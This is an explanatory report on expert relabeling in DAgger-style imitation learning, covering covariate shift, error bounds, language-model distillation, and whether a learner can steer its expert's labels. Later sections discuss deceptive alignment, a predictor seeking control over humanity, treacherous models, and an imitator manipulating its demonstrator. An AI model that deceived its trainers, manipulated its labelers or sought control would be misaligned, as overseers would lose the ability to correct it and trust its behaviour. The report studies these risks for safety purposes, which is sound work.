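# Expert relabeling in DAgger-style imitation learning: can a learner steer its labels by choosing the states?

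## How DAgger collects expert labels

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns to act by copying an expert, either a person or another program. It learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, where a state is the situation as the learner observes it. In interactive imitation learning, the learner acts first, the expert then gives the right action for the states the learner reached, and the learner is trained on those answers, called labels. The classic algorithm of this kind is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to fix a weakness in behavior cloning, an older and simpler method.

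### Behavior cloning and covariate shift

Behavior cloning is supervised learning on a fixed set of expert demonstrations. The expert performs the task while a recorder stores each state with the action the expert took there, and training then fits a policy to predict the actions from the states. In an early example, Pomerleau trained a neural network called ALVINN to drive a modified Chevy van by learning from a human driver's reactions.

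Supervised learning assumes that a model will be used on cases like those it was trained on. A policy breaks this assumption because its actions affect which states it sees next. The difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner encounters when it acts is called covariate shift. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a driving example. In recordings of a person stopping at a yellow light, a driver who is braking at one instant is nearly always braking at the next, so a cloned policy can fit the recordings very well by repeating its last action. If this policy brakes once by mistake on the road, it will keep braking, because it repeats its last action.

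Ross and colleagues found a similar problem in Super Mario Bros. Their expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed Mario pressed against one. The cloned player often got stuck in that position. More demonstrations did not help, because each new one contained the same early jump.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) had already shown in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. In a rough version of the argument, the learner errs with probability ε at each step while it is in states the expert visits. Over T steps, the chance that it ever strays from those states is at most Tε. Once it has strayed, it may be wrong at every remaining step, of which there are at most T, so the expected number of mistakes is at most T²ε.

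That is a worst case, and many tasks are easier. Spencer and colleagues describe an easy regime in which the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. With enough data, ε then approaches zero and the quadratic term shrinks too. They found that plain cloning did very well on the benchmarks common at the time, and concluded that those benchmarks were too simple to show errors compounding.

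### The loop

DAgger attacks covariate shift by collecting labels in the states that the learner itself brings about. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial policy.
2. In each round, form a mixed policy: at every time step the expert chooses the action with probability β, and the learner chooses it otherwise.
3. Run the mixed policy for one or more trajectories of T steps (the rollout) and record the states it visits.
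4. Ask the expert for the right action at every visited state, whoever was acting there, and store each state with the expert's answer.
5. Add these pairs to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
6. Train a new policy on the whole collection by ordinary supervised learning, and begin the next round with it.
7. After the last round, return the policy that does best on validation.

The weight β usually starts at 1, which makes the first round plain behavior cloning. After that it can drop to zero immediately or decay geometrically; the theory requires only that its average over the rounds tends to zero. Some early expert control can help, because a poor first learner spends its rollouts in states that a better one would never visit. In the Mario experiment, where stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 long, the average distance per stage was 3,030 when β was halved each round and 2,980 when it fell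 to zero after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that this small gain came from the expert occasionally freeing Mario from a spot where he would otherwise have produced thousands of near-identical data points.

DAgger's central step is to query the expert at every visited state, so the action the system carries out can differ from the action recorded in the data. Suppose the learner steers a car toward the verge. The car goes that way, but the dataset pairs the view from that position with the expert's answer, "steer back". A set of clean demonstrations lacks recoveries of this kind.

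DAgger keeps the states from earlier rounds in its dataset, so each retraining step picks the policy that would have done best over all rounds so far. In online learning, this rule is called Follow-The-Leader. For suitable losses, its average regret, meaning its average loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight, goes to zero as the rounds accumulate. At least one policy in the sequence therefore does nearly as well on its own states as the best fixed policy does on the pooled states. Validation is used to find that policy, but the guarantee also holds for a policy drawn at random from the sequence, so the theory does not require this selection step. This matters for whether training could ever reward a learner for eliciting convenient labels.

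Ross and colleagues tried the loop with a human expert on one track of the racing game Super Tux Kart. The expert supplied the correct joystick position for each game image, and the learner was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel version of that image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled states. Cloning did not improve with more data because the expert's laps were so similar. After five rounds, DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it stayed on the track every time.

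### Two bounds

The 2011 analysis compares the total cost of the learner, J(π), with that of the expert, J(π∗), where each step costs between 0 and 1. Three quantities enter. T is the number of steps in an episode. ε is the learner's expected error per step: the probability that it picks a different action from the expert, or a training loss that is at least as large as that probability. And u is the most that a single departure from the expert's action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bounds are

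- for behavior cloning: J(π) ≤ J(π∗) + T²ε
- for a policy with error ε on its own states: J(π) ≤ J(π∗) + uTε

To prove the second bound, Ross and colleagues imagine a run in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. Lengthening the learner's part by one step adds at most u times the probability that the two disagree at that step. Summing over all T steps gives uTε. DAgger's guarantee is slightly looser, by a constant that does not grow with T. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, some policy in the sequence meets this looser bound, with ε set to the error of the best policy in hindsight.

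For an episode of 50 steps with ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the cloning bound on the extra cost is 50² × 0.001 = 2.5, and the second bound is 1 × 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. The additive constant in DAgger's guarantee could easily be much larger than 0.05, so these figures illustrate how the bounds scale rather than predict a result. The second bound also depends heavily on u, which stays small for tasks of any length if the expert can undo a mistake within a few steps. If one wrong move ruins the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and with u = 50 the second bound is also 2.5.

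The two bounds also define ε differently, as the error on the expert's states in the cloning bound and as the error on the learner's own states in the other. A cloned policy with an error of 0.001 on the demonstrations may have a far larger error on the states it reaches itself, so putting the measured 0.001 into both formulas does not establish a fiftyfold gain. DAgger has to train on the learner's states to achieve a low ε there.

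How much labeling interaction saves depends on whether one counts whole trajectories or single states. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, start from a finding that no method improves on cloning in general when labeled trajectories are counted. They then count single labeled states, assuming a deterministic expert whose policy lies within the learner's class. Their variant of DAgger queries one state per round, and the bound on its shortfall is proportional to uT divided by the number of labels. The bound for cloning has R in place of u, where R is the largest total reward an episode can yield. Interaction is therefore better when mistakes can be repaired with little loss of reward (u much smaller than R), provided a live label does not take too much more effort than a recorded one. In simulated robot control, the variant matched or beat cloning on several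 tasks with half the labels.

### Language-model students

A language model writing a long answer is in much the same position as the cloned driver, because it conditions each token (a word or piece of a word) on everything it has already written, including its mistakes. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) define the state as the prompt plus the response so far. In this setting, researchers call the learner the student and the expert the teacher.

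On-policy distillation trains a student language model on text it wrote itself, with a teacher model scoring each token. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, names DAgger as an inspiration and compares the method to a chess teacher who grades each of a novice's own moves, from blunder to brilliant. It compares training on the teacher's text to watching a grandmaster, who plays from positions a novice will rarely reach. In the post, a token's score is the logarithm of the probability the teacher gave it minus the logarithm of the probability the student gave it, so the score is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the student wrote a token after giving it probability 0.5, and the teacher gave it only 0.05, the score is about −2.3 and training makes the token less likely.

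DAgger's expert supplies its own action, whereas the teacher in on-policy distillation grades the action the student took. This grading requires access to the teacher's token probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) lists corrections, critiques and preferences as substitutes when only the teacher's text is available. It places on-policy distillation under the same principle as interactive imitation learning, which is to supervise the learner on the states it visits.

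The original loop is also in use. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied it to software agents. These are language models that receive a report of a bug in a real code repository, then search files and edit code over many turns before submitting a patch. The state is the whole history of the session. The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. At each turn, a weighted random choice decided whether the teacher or the student would act, and the teacher supplied a label either way. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of such repair tasks.

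| Training method | 4B student, tasks solved | 8B student, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Behavior cloning on successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger-style training | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger-style training beat on-policy distillation, the best baseline, by 3.9 and 3.6 points for the two students. Li and colleagues scored only 466 of the 500 tasks because the rest would not build on their system, so these gains amount to about 18 and 17 tasks. Each score has a sampling error of around two points. Both students improved, which makes a real advantage more likely, but its size is uncertain. A separate measurement bears more directly on covariate shift. On states that the 4B student itself visited, the cloned student's divergence from the teacher fell to about 0.10 early in training and then rose again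 to 0.126. Under DAgger-style training, it stayed near 0.10.

The recipe differs from the 2011 loop in ways that limit what it can show about a learner's influence. Li and colleagues trained each of the five rounds on a fresh batch instead of the pooled data, and they discarded runs that ended without a valid patch. They lowered β only from 1.0 to 0.6, so although the student influenced which states came up, the teacher was expected to take three of every five turns even in the last rounds.

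### The expert as a function of the state

In all of this mathematics, the expert is a function of the state alone, written π∗(s). Ross and colleagues write each round's data as pairs of s and π∗(s), so the label doesn't depend on the round number, the learner's policy, or the action the learner just displayed. Li and Zhang model the expert as an oracle that returns π∗(s) for any state the learner submits. Li and colleagues let the teacher's label be random, but draw it from a distribution that depends only on the state. The bounds need this assumption because, if the label for a given state could change with the learner's behavior, ε would measure the distance to a changing expert, and there would be no single expert whose cost J(π∗) could serve as the standard.

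Real experts don't fit the formula as neatly. The Mario planner could use the game's full internal state, but the learner saw only features of the image, so two moments that looked identical to the learner could receive different labels. The kart expert was a person moving a joystick in response to images. Spencer and colleagues describe this kind of live labeling as cognitively challenging. When the expert is a teacher model, the state includes the student's writing, and Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead the student once that writing contains an error.

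A learner under DAgger plainly influences which states the expert labels. Does choosing the states also give it any hold on the answers?

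## Influence on which states are labeled and influence on what the labels say

Whether the learner can influence the label a given state receives depends on what else the expert responds to. A person labeling a drive may react to how the car has behaved over the last minute, or to the action the learner has just displayed on the screen. These influences make up the label context, c.

The learner's rollout produces a state s and a context c with probability d(s, c). The expert then chooses action a as the label with probability E(a | s, c). Changing the learner's policy changes d but not E, which describes the expert.

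DAgger stores the state and the answer but not the context. Among all stored examples of one state, the share labeled a is therefore an average over the contexts in which that state came up. Weighting these averages by how often each state occurs gives the share of label a in the whole dataset:

- average label at s = Σ_c d(c | s) E(a | s, c)
- overall label rate = Σ_s d(s) × (average label at s)

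Here d(c | s) is the proportion of visits to s that came with context c. State selection is a change in d(s), whereas label influence is a change in the average label at a fixed state. Ross and colleagues built DAgger around state selection, but their π∗(s) does not depend on c, so it cannot represent label influence.

### Two worked examples

Suppose the expert answers "brake" 90% of the time when the car is close behind another and 10% of the time on an open road, whatever the learner did before. An early learner splits its time evenly between these two states, so the overall "brake" rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. A later learner tailgates and spends 80% of its time close behind other cars, which raises the rate to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The expert's "brake" rate within each state is unchanged, so the increase comes entirely from which states the learner visits.

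A learner has label influence when its behavior changes the expert's answers for the same state. For example, suppose a car is at a certain speed and distance behind a truck, and the expert answers "brake" with probability 0.9 if the learner has been driving erratically and 0.5 if it has been driving smoothly. If the learner is erratic on 20% of its visits to this state, the average label is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. If it is erratic on 80% of them, the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

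The "brake" rate rises by 0.24 in both examples, so the overall rate alone doesn't distinguish them. In the truck example, the rise is the product of the 0.4 difference in the expert's answers between the two contexts and the 0.6 difference in the share of erratic visits between the two learners. If either difference is zero, there is no label influence. An expert who gets careless late in the afternoon answers differently in different contexts, but the learner has no effect on the time of day. If the expert is a program that reads only the car's current position, a learner can change the context by swerving, but the program's answers don't depend on that context.

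The causal paths differ too. In the tailgating example, the policy determines the learner's actions, the actions determine the car's position, and the position determines the expert's answer. Once the position is fixed, the learner has no further effect on the answer. In the truck example, the learner's actions also affect the expert's impression of the driving, which in turn affects the answer. This second path does not pass through the state, so fixing the state does not block it.

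### Putting the context into the state

A theorist could object that label influence appears only because the state is defined too narrowly. If the state includes the recent driving, there are two states behind the truck, "after erratic driving" with a "brake" rate of 0.9 and "after smooth driving" with a rate of 0.5. The expert is again a fixed function of the state, and the learner only changes how often each state comes up, so the arithmetic is the same as in the tailgating example.

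This is a good objection, because the enlarged state supplies the single expert policy that DAgger's analysis needs as its standard. A policy whose input includes the recent driving can also fit both rates, 0.9 and 0.5, instead of a blend of the two. Spencer and colleagues make a related argument about the car that keeps braking because it braked a moment ago. They argue that as long as the policy's input includes the earlier action, the failure is ordinary covariate shift, and enough data covering every state would fix it. If an unobserved cause affects both the state and the expert's action, the failure persists even with unlimited data.

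A full record of past observations and actions can replace c in the enlarged state. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023) shows that if the learner's representation captures everything this record implies about the hidden condition of the world, the probability of each hidden condition given the representation does not depend on the policy. Intuitively, once the actions are on record, it makes no difference which policy chose them. With a poorer representation, the probability does depend on the policy. If a human expert remembers the learner's mistakes from earlier rounds, the record would presumably have to include those rounds too.

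But enlarging the state in the analysis does not give the deployed policy any new inputs. Behind the truck, a policy that cannot see c can learn only one "brake" rate. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that such a student learns the teacher's average answer, given what the student can see. Their example has four doors. The first opens with a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the teacher knows which one gives 2. The teacher always opens that door, so the student learns to pick among the three at random and gets an average reward of −2/3, when it could have got 1 by working out the code.

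In the door example, the learner has no effect on which door pays, so the average it learns is at least stable. In the truck example, the average can change between rounds because its weights depend on how the learner drives. Suppose the learner is erratic on 80% of its visits in one round and, having improved, on 20% in the next. The expert's average "brake" rate then falls from 0.82 to 0.58. DAgger pools the rounds, so with equally many visits in each, the stored rate is (0.82 + 0.58) / 2 = 0.70. That is too high for the way the learner now drives, and it falls between the two rates the expert uses.

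A learner can influence its labels even if the expert's way of labeling stays fixed. The Mario planner, for instance, could use internal game states that the learner could not see. If a new policy changes which internal states tend to produce a given image, the average label for that image changes, even though the planner labels each state as before.

Enlarging the state also doesn't help when c should not matter. For example, an expert might see the learner's proposed action before answering and tend to go along with it, saying "brake" on the same stretch of road 90% of the time when the screen shows "brake" and 50% of the time when it shows "coast". If the state includes the displayed action, this expert is a valid fixed function. A learner that fits it without error has learned to agree with its own proposals, and DAgger's bound then guarantees a cost close to that of an expert who defers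 to the learner. The mathematics provides no way to detect this mistake, so someone has to decide beforehand which parts of the context are evidence about the right action. This is harder to decide for a language model, because the text the student has written is both the state and a possible source of bias.

### Legitimate, accidental and steered

Labels can legitimately depend to some extent on the learner's behavior, because the history carries information about the task. A car that has been swerving may be on ice, where it is right to brake earlier, so an expert who ignored the swerving would give worse labels. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) analyzes tasks in which the expert knows a fact like this and the learner has to infer it. If the history eventually reveals the fact, and the learner can recover from its mistakes until then, interactive methods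 whose policies use the whole history can match the expert's average performance over time. Methods that train only on the expert's own runs struggle to do so.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes how an agent that reads its own history can mistake its past actions for evidence about the task, an error the paper calls a delusion. A model trained on recordings of an expert who could see ice on the road learns to associate braking with ice. If it later brakes by accident, it may infer that the road is icy and keep braking. The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, so that it learns about the road only from what happens after it brakes. The problem arises only when a hidden factor links actions and observations.

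Labels can also depend on the learner's behavior in ways that are unwanted but accidental. For example, an expert who has watched ten near-misses may lose patience and answer "brake" to everything. The learner's behavior has then changed the labels for reasons unrelated to the road, which may make the resulting policy worse. But training did not reward the learner for wearing the expert down, so there is no reason to expect the effect to grow as training continues.

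Steering is influence that training reinforces because it lowers the learner's loss. This could happen in the truck example if a policy always answers "brake" in that state and is scored by the share of labels it disagrees with. Its error is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 if it arrives after erratic driving 20% of the time, but 0.18 if it arrives that way 80% of the time. The policy gives the same answer in both cases and is no better at judging distances in the second. Its loss is lower only because its driving made the expert more predictable.

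A possible payoff is not yet steering. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study algorithms that change their own data and distinguish three conditions:

- An incentive is present if the behavior would improve performance.
- It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behavior more often than chance.
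- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

The truck example contains an incentive. Whether DAgger reveals it depends on whether the training gradient accounts for the learner's effect on the context. The definitions also suggest that an experiment could distinguish steering from accidental influence by training a second learner that gains nothing from influencing the expert. If both learners shift the labels equally, the influence is probably accidental.

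A learner can also influence which states are labeled. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It could raise its score by driving away readers who are hard to predict, which changes who is in the data, or by changing what a given reader likes, which changes the labels. They add that such shifts are often desirable. For example, a collision alarm that works well reduces how often the collisions it predicts actually happen.

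### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of models that change their own data. It replaces the usual fixed data distribution with a map D(θ), the distribution over features and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In its standard example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and so charges high interest, which makes default more likely. D(θ) covers changes in the features and changes in the outcomes at given features. These correspond to state selection and label influence, but D(θ) does not by itself separate them.

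Later work studies changes in outcomes separately, as outcome performativity. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a school district that predicts which students will fail to graduate and then spends extra resources on them. The students' features stay the same, but the prediction affects whether they graduate. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) writes the outcome probability as a function of both the features and the prediction, which corresponds to an expert who sees the learner's proposed action before answering. It also cites models in which only a wrong prediction affects the outcome. The corresponding expert would answer differently only after seeing a mistake.

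*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) uses a formula similar to the one for the average label. It writes the outcome probability at given features as an average over the predictions the model might make, weighted by how often the model makes each one. The paper then examines when recorded data can reveal the effect of a prediction. If the model always makes the same prediction for the same features, the data cannot in general separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features, even if the predictions are recorded. Random variation in the predictions solves this problem, and under further assumptions so can certain mismatches between the form of the model and that of the outcome. For DAgger, this suggests that a log of contexts will reliably reveal label influence only if the same state appears in different contexts.

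A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how influence on outcomes can differ from steering. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. The model predicts the probability 1/2 + θX, so ε measures how strongly the prediction moves the coin. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, starting at θ = 0 and repeatedly refitting the model to the coin's latest behavior gives θ = 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that limit, the model predicts heads with probability 0.75 when X = +1, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The value of θ that minimizes squared error, accounting for the model's effect on the coin, is μ/(1 − 2ε), about 0.33. With that value, the model predicts 0.83 when X = +1, but the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the more extreme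 predictions make the coin easier to predict.

Refitting influences the coin, but it stops at the accurate model. Reaching the exaggerating model requires an optimizer that credits a model for its effect on the outcome. DAgger's retraining resembles refitting, although it pools data from all rounds, while the coin example uses only the latest round's.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split a model's loss after deployment into its loss on the current data and the change in loss caused by the shift in data. They call lowering the first part "learning" and lowering the second part "steering". For the policy that always answers "brake" behind the truck, when erratic driving rises from 20% to 80%, the first part stays at 0.42 and the second part is −0.24. They count any such fall in loss as steering, but steering in the narrower sense also requires that training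 reinforce the behavior that caused the fall.

### Uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) sets out conditions under which a learner cannot control what it is taught. The agent in the paper learns its reward function, the rule that scores its behavior, while already trying to earn that reward. The learning process is called uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal the reward function but cannot change it. A weaker condition, unriggable, requires only that no policy can shift the expected reward function.

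Their running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the reply as final. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable because either parent just reports a fact. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, without changing either parent's answer. This is state selection if the child is recording what each parent thinks. But if the child wants a single answer about which career is right, the choice of parent is part of the context, and the child has influenced the label. The distinction between the two kinds of influence therefore depends on what the labels are supposed to describe.

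Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of this problem. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent learned to ask her before collecting the money. This scored 9.5, although going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 on the banker reward function. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. Its reward function then stayed an even mixture of the two careers, and taking the money scored 4.9 on that mixture but −0.1 on the correct function. These agents are scored on the reward function they are learning, so they benefit from answers that make reward easier to earn. DAgger's learner is trained only to fit the labels it has received, and it benefits from a convenient label only if training credits it for causing that label.

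A process can meet the weaker condition and still let the agent change what it is rewarded for, as another of their examples shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. White is the rewarded side half the time either way, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can now succeed by losing on purpose. This reverses the tailgating example, because the overall rate stays the same while the answer in every state flips. A test for label influence therefore has to compare the labels state by state.

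## The case that state selection leaves the labels alone

If the expert looks only at the current state, a learner can't change the labels by choosing which states to visit. The formula for the average label at a state s then doesn't depend on the context, so a rollout can change only how often s comes up. The same is true if the expert labels at random. If it says "brake" 70% of the time at s, the learner can't change that probability.

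A program can meet this condition exactly if its parameters stay frozen, it keeps no memory between queries, and its input contains only the state. Engineers can test for this by submitting the same state after two very different rollouts and comparing the answers. The Mario planner would not qualify because it has access to hidden game states. A frozen language model qualifies if the state includes all the text the model reads, although the student may have written much of that text.

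A human expert's labels can depend on mood and memory as well as the state, so the case needs a further argument for human experts. One such argument is that correct labels for the learner's mistakes teach it to correct them. Suppose a learner drifts onto the verge for 300 of the 1,000 steps in a lap. Whatever caused the drift, that lap adds 300 examples of "steer back" to the data. As retraining reduces the drift, later laps add fewer. The learner's influence over the states therefore tends to undo the behavior that produced it. This holds even if the expert's answers vary, since saying "brake" on a tense day and "ease off" on a calm one does little harm if both actions are safe. But the expert must still be right in odd situations that the learner has created.

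### Manipulation as bad imitation

A learner that swerved to unsettle the person labeling its drive would also be imitating badly, because an expert driver would not do this. The labels it received would train it to stop. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter expect an imitator to act mostly as its mentor would, because it aims to imitate.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this reasoning to the most extreme case, human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had such control. An AI that took over and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human. Because training pushes an advanced imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, they argue, anyone who predicts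 catastrophe has to show in detail how training would fail to prevent it.

They rebut six arguments that it might fail. Four have little to do with the people who supply the data: imaginary beings who plant errors in a predictor's hypotheses, a preference for optimal behavior because it is simpler to describe than human behavior, a model that acts out a story about a superintelligence, and a planning routine that escapes its role inside a simulation of human thought. The other two are more relevant to influence over an expert.

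Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that good prediction can require decisions about what to think about, so a predictor might contain a goal-directed component that makes them. That component might then seek control over humanity to devote more resources to accurate prediction. If it used its control to make people easier to predict, it would be steering in this report's sense. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component would have no reason to believe it could affect people at all. The only visible effects of its choices have been inside the computation that produces a prediction. A model of the world limited to those effects fits its experience and is much simpler than one that includes effects on the Earth. Anything that happens after the prediction comes out is also irrelevant to making that prediction accurate.

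The other argument is about deceptive alignment, in which a network imitates well during training to protect its own goals from parameter updates, then acts on those goals once deployed. Such a network would be influencing its updates after the labels had been given. Cohen and Hutter reply that the scheming component would have no need to model a world that lasts beyond the next update, since it never observes the network affecting the real world. They add that the component's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of the part that predicts human behavior. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the component. They concede that this second reply is not conclusive.

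Neither rebuttal addresses online relabeling. The training that Cohen and Hutter describe uses "historical contexts and historical actions", so people have produced all the labels before the learner acts, and it cannot influence them. In DAgger, the learner can observe the consequences of its actions in its next input at every step, so the reply that it never sees its effects on the world no longer works. The point that later effects don't matter to a component whose goal covers a single prediction still stands, but it depends on how training assigns credit.

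Their basic argument carries over to relabeling better, but it rules out only influence that no human would attempt. People often influence one another's judgments by flattering, hesitating visibly or repeating a question, and a learner that picked up these habits from human data would be imitating well. The argument also covers only pure imitation. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that keeping a reward-seeking agent close to a Bayesian imitator can fail to restrain it.

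### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

A more rigorous version of the case allows the expert to react to everything that has happened. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) call the learner the imitator and the expert the demonstrator. The demonstrator's choices and the environment's responses may both depend on the entire history of actions and observations, and nothing ever resets. Earlier theory, including the analysis of DAgger, assumed that episodes restart, which Cohen and colleagues compare to giving a driving program a new car after every crash. Their setting also suits a human expert who still remembers earlier rounds after the task restarts.

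The imitator works as follows.

1. It starts with a countable list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a positive prior weight. The list could contain every program that runs in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs.
2. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the action. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence.
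3. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of the model itself and all models ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
4. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model assigns, and it takes the action with that probability.
5. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it queries the demonstrator, whose choice is then carried out.

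Suppose the imitator is behind the truck with two models left. One gives "brake" a probability of 0.9 and "coast" 0.1, and the other gives 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it brakes with probability 0.7, coasts with probability 0.1 and queries with the remaining 0.2. If the second model is the true one, the overall chance of braking is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, which is 1.2, or 1 + θ, times the demonstrator's own 0.7. As long as the true model is among those kept, no action's probability can exceed the demonstrator's by a larger factor. The imitator also never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take, because the lowest probability for that action is zero.

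Cohen and colleagues prove that queries become rare. The expected sum of θ³, where θ is the query probability, is finite over unlimited time. θ therefore approaches zero, although the queries may never stop. If θ fell as 1/√t, for example, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the imitator would still make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the true model stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If it stays, the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's.

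Their main theorem applies to any event in the first t steps that would be unlikely if the demonstrator acted throughout. It puts an upper limit on the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model remains among those kept. This limit falls to zero as the demonstrator's probability of the event does. The proof multiplies the factors of 1 + θ along the run and uses the rarity of queries to limit the product.

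In a simulation of the method, the demonstrator is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, the agent chooses four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each feature is "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 candidate models across the three clients. A client quits if the recommendations start to look as though they came from the wrong probabilities. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator made about 487 queries per run, and no client quit. A client wants a recommendation at three steps in eight on average, so the agent had to handle only about 4% of the requests. After 1,000 steps in one run, the kept models gave one recommendation probabilities between 0.111 and 0.444. The best-supported model gave 0.222, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.111.

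### A bound on manipulating the demonstrator

The theorem applies to any event definable by actions and observations, including manipulation of the demonstrator. For example, the event could be that a misleading message goes out and the demonstrator then approves a payment to a stranger. The theorem doesn't assume that the demonstrator would see through the message, and the demonstrator may well approve the payment every time such a message appears. The event stays rare because a demonstrator acting alone would hardly ever send the message, so an imitator that asks when unsure would hardly ever send it either.

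This claim differs from the one about a fixed program. The labels may depend heavily on context, but the imitator seldom creates a context that the demonstrator wouldn't have created. The theorem doesn't protect against forms of influence that the demonstrator often uses. It also doesn't cover a private change in the demonstrator's judgment until that change shows up in an action or an observation.

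The proven limit is extremely loose. Take a favorable case with two actions, 100 steps, a prior weight of 1/2 on the true model and α = 0.01. These values give s = 2 × 0.01⁻³ × (24 × 2 + 12) = 1.2 × 10⁸. The limit on the imitator's probability of an event then falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of it is below roughly e to the power −(100² × s)^(1/3), or about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰⁰. The theorem is uninformative for any more likely event, unless the true demonstrator would never take one of the actions involved. The simulation suggests that the method does far better than the proofs guarantee. With equal prior weights, the theorem on queries limits the sum of θ³ in the simulation only to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the imitator needed fewer than 500 queries on average.

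The theorem also requires the demonstrator and the environment to be "fair", meaning that their responses may depend on which actions occurred but not on who chose them. A demonstrator who grows impatient after erratic driving is fair if their own erratic driving would have had the same effect. One who trusts the machine's choices more than their own is not fair, and neither is one who answers carelessly after the fiftieth query of the day. Cohen and colleagues defend the condition by asking what imitation could accomplish if the world treated identical actions differently depending on who took them. But human experts usually know when a machine is driving, and that knowledge is likely to influence their labels.

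The list of candidate models must also include the true demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic in many contexts. This requirement matters particularly for manipulation, because a list containing only experts who respond to the road would leave out a suggestible one. Computation is also an obstacle. Restricting the list to linear-time programs makes the imitator computable in principle, but there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and a useful model of a person would be far longer.

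Even if all these conditions held, the guarantee would not cover DAgger. The conservative imitator hands over control when it is unsure, whereas a DAgger learner keeps acting on its own judgment and collects corrections. Defenders of DAgger can point to the value of labels on the learner's mistakes, but the theorem applies to an imitator designed to avoid those mistakes.

### Replies in the forum discussion

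The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presented an early version of the work. Its title refers to the risk that training selects a model with goals of its own, which predicts well until it can gain from a deliberate error. Commenters called such models treacherous. The imitator guards against them by acting only where all the kept models allow it, so a single non-treacherous model among them can force a query.

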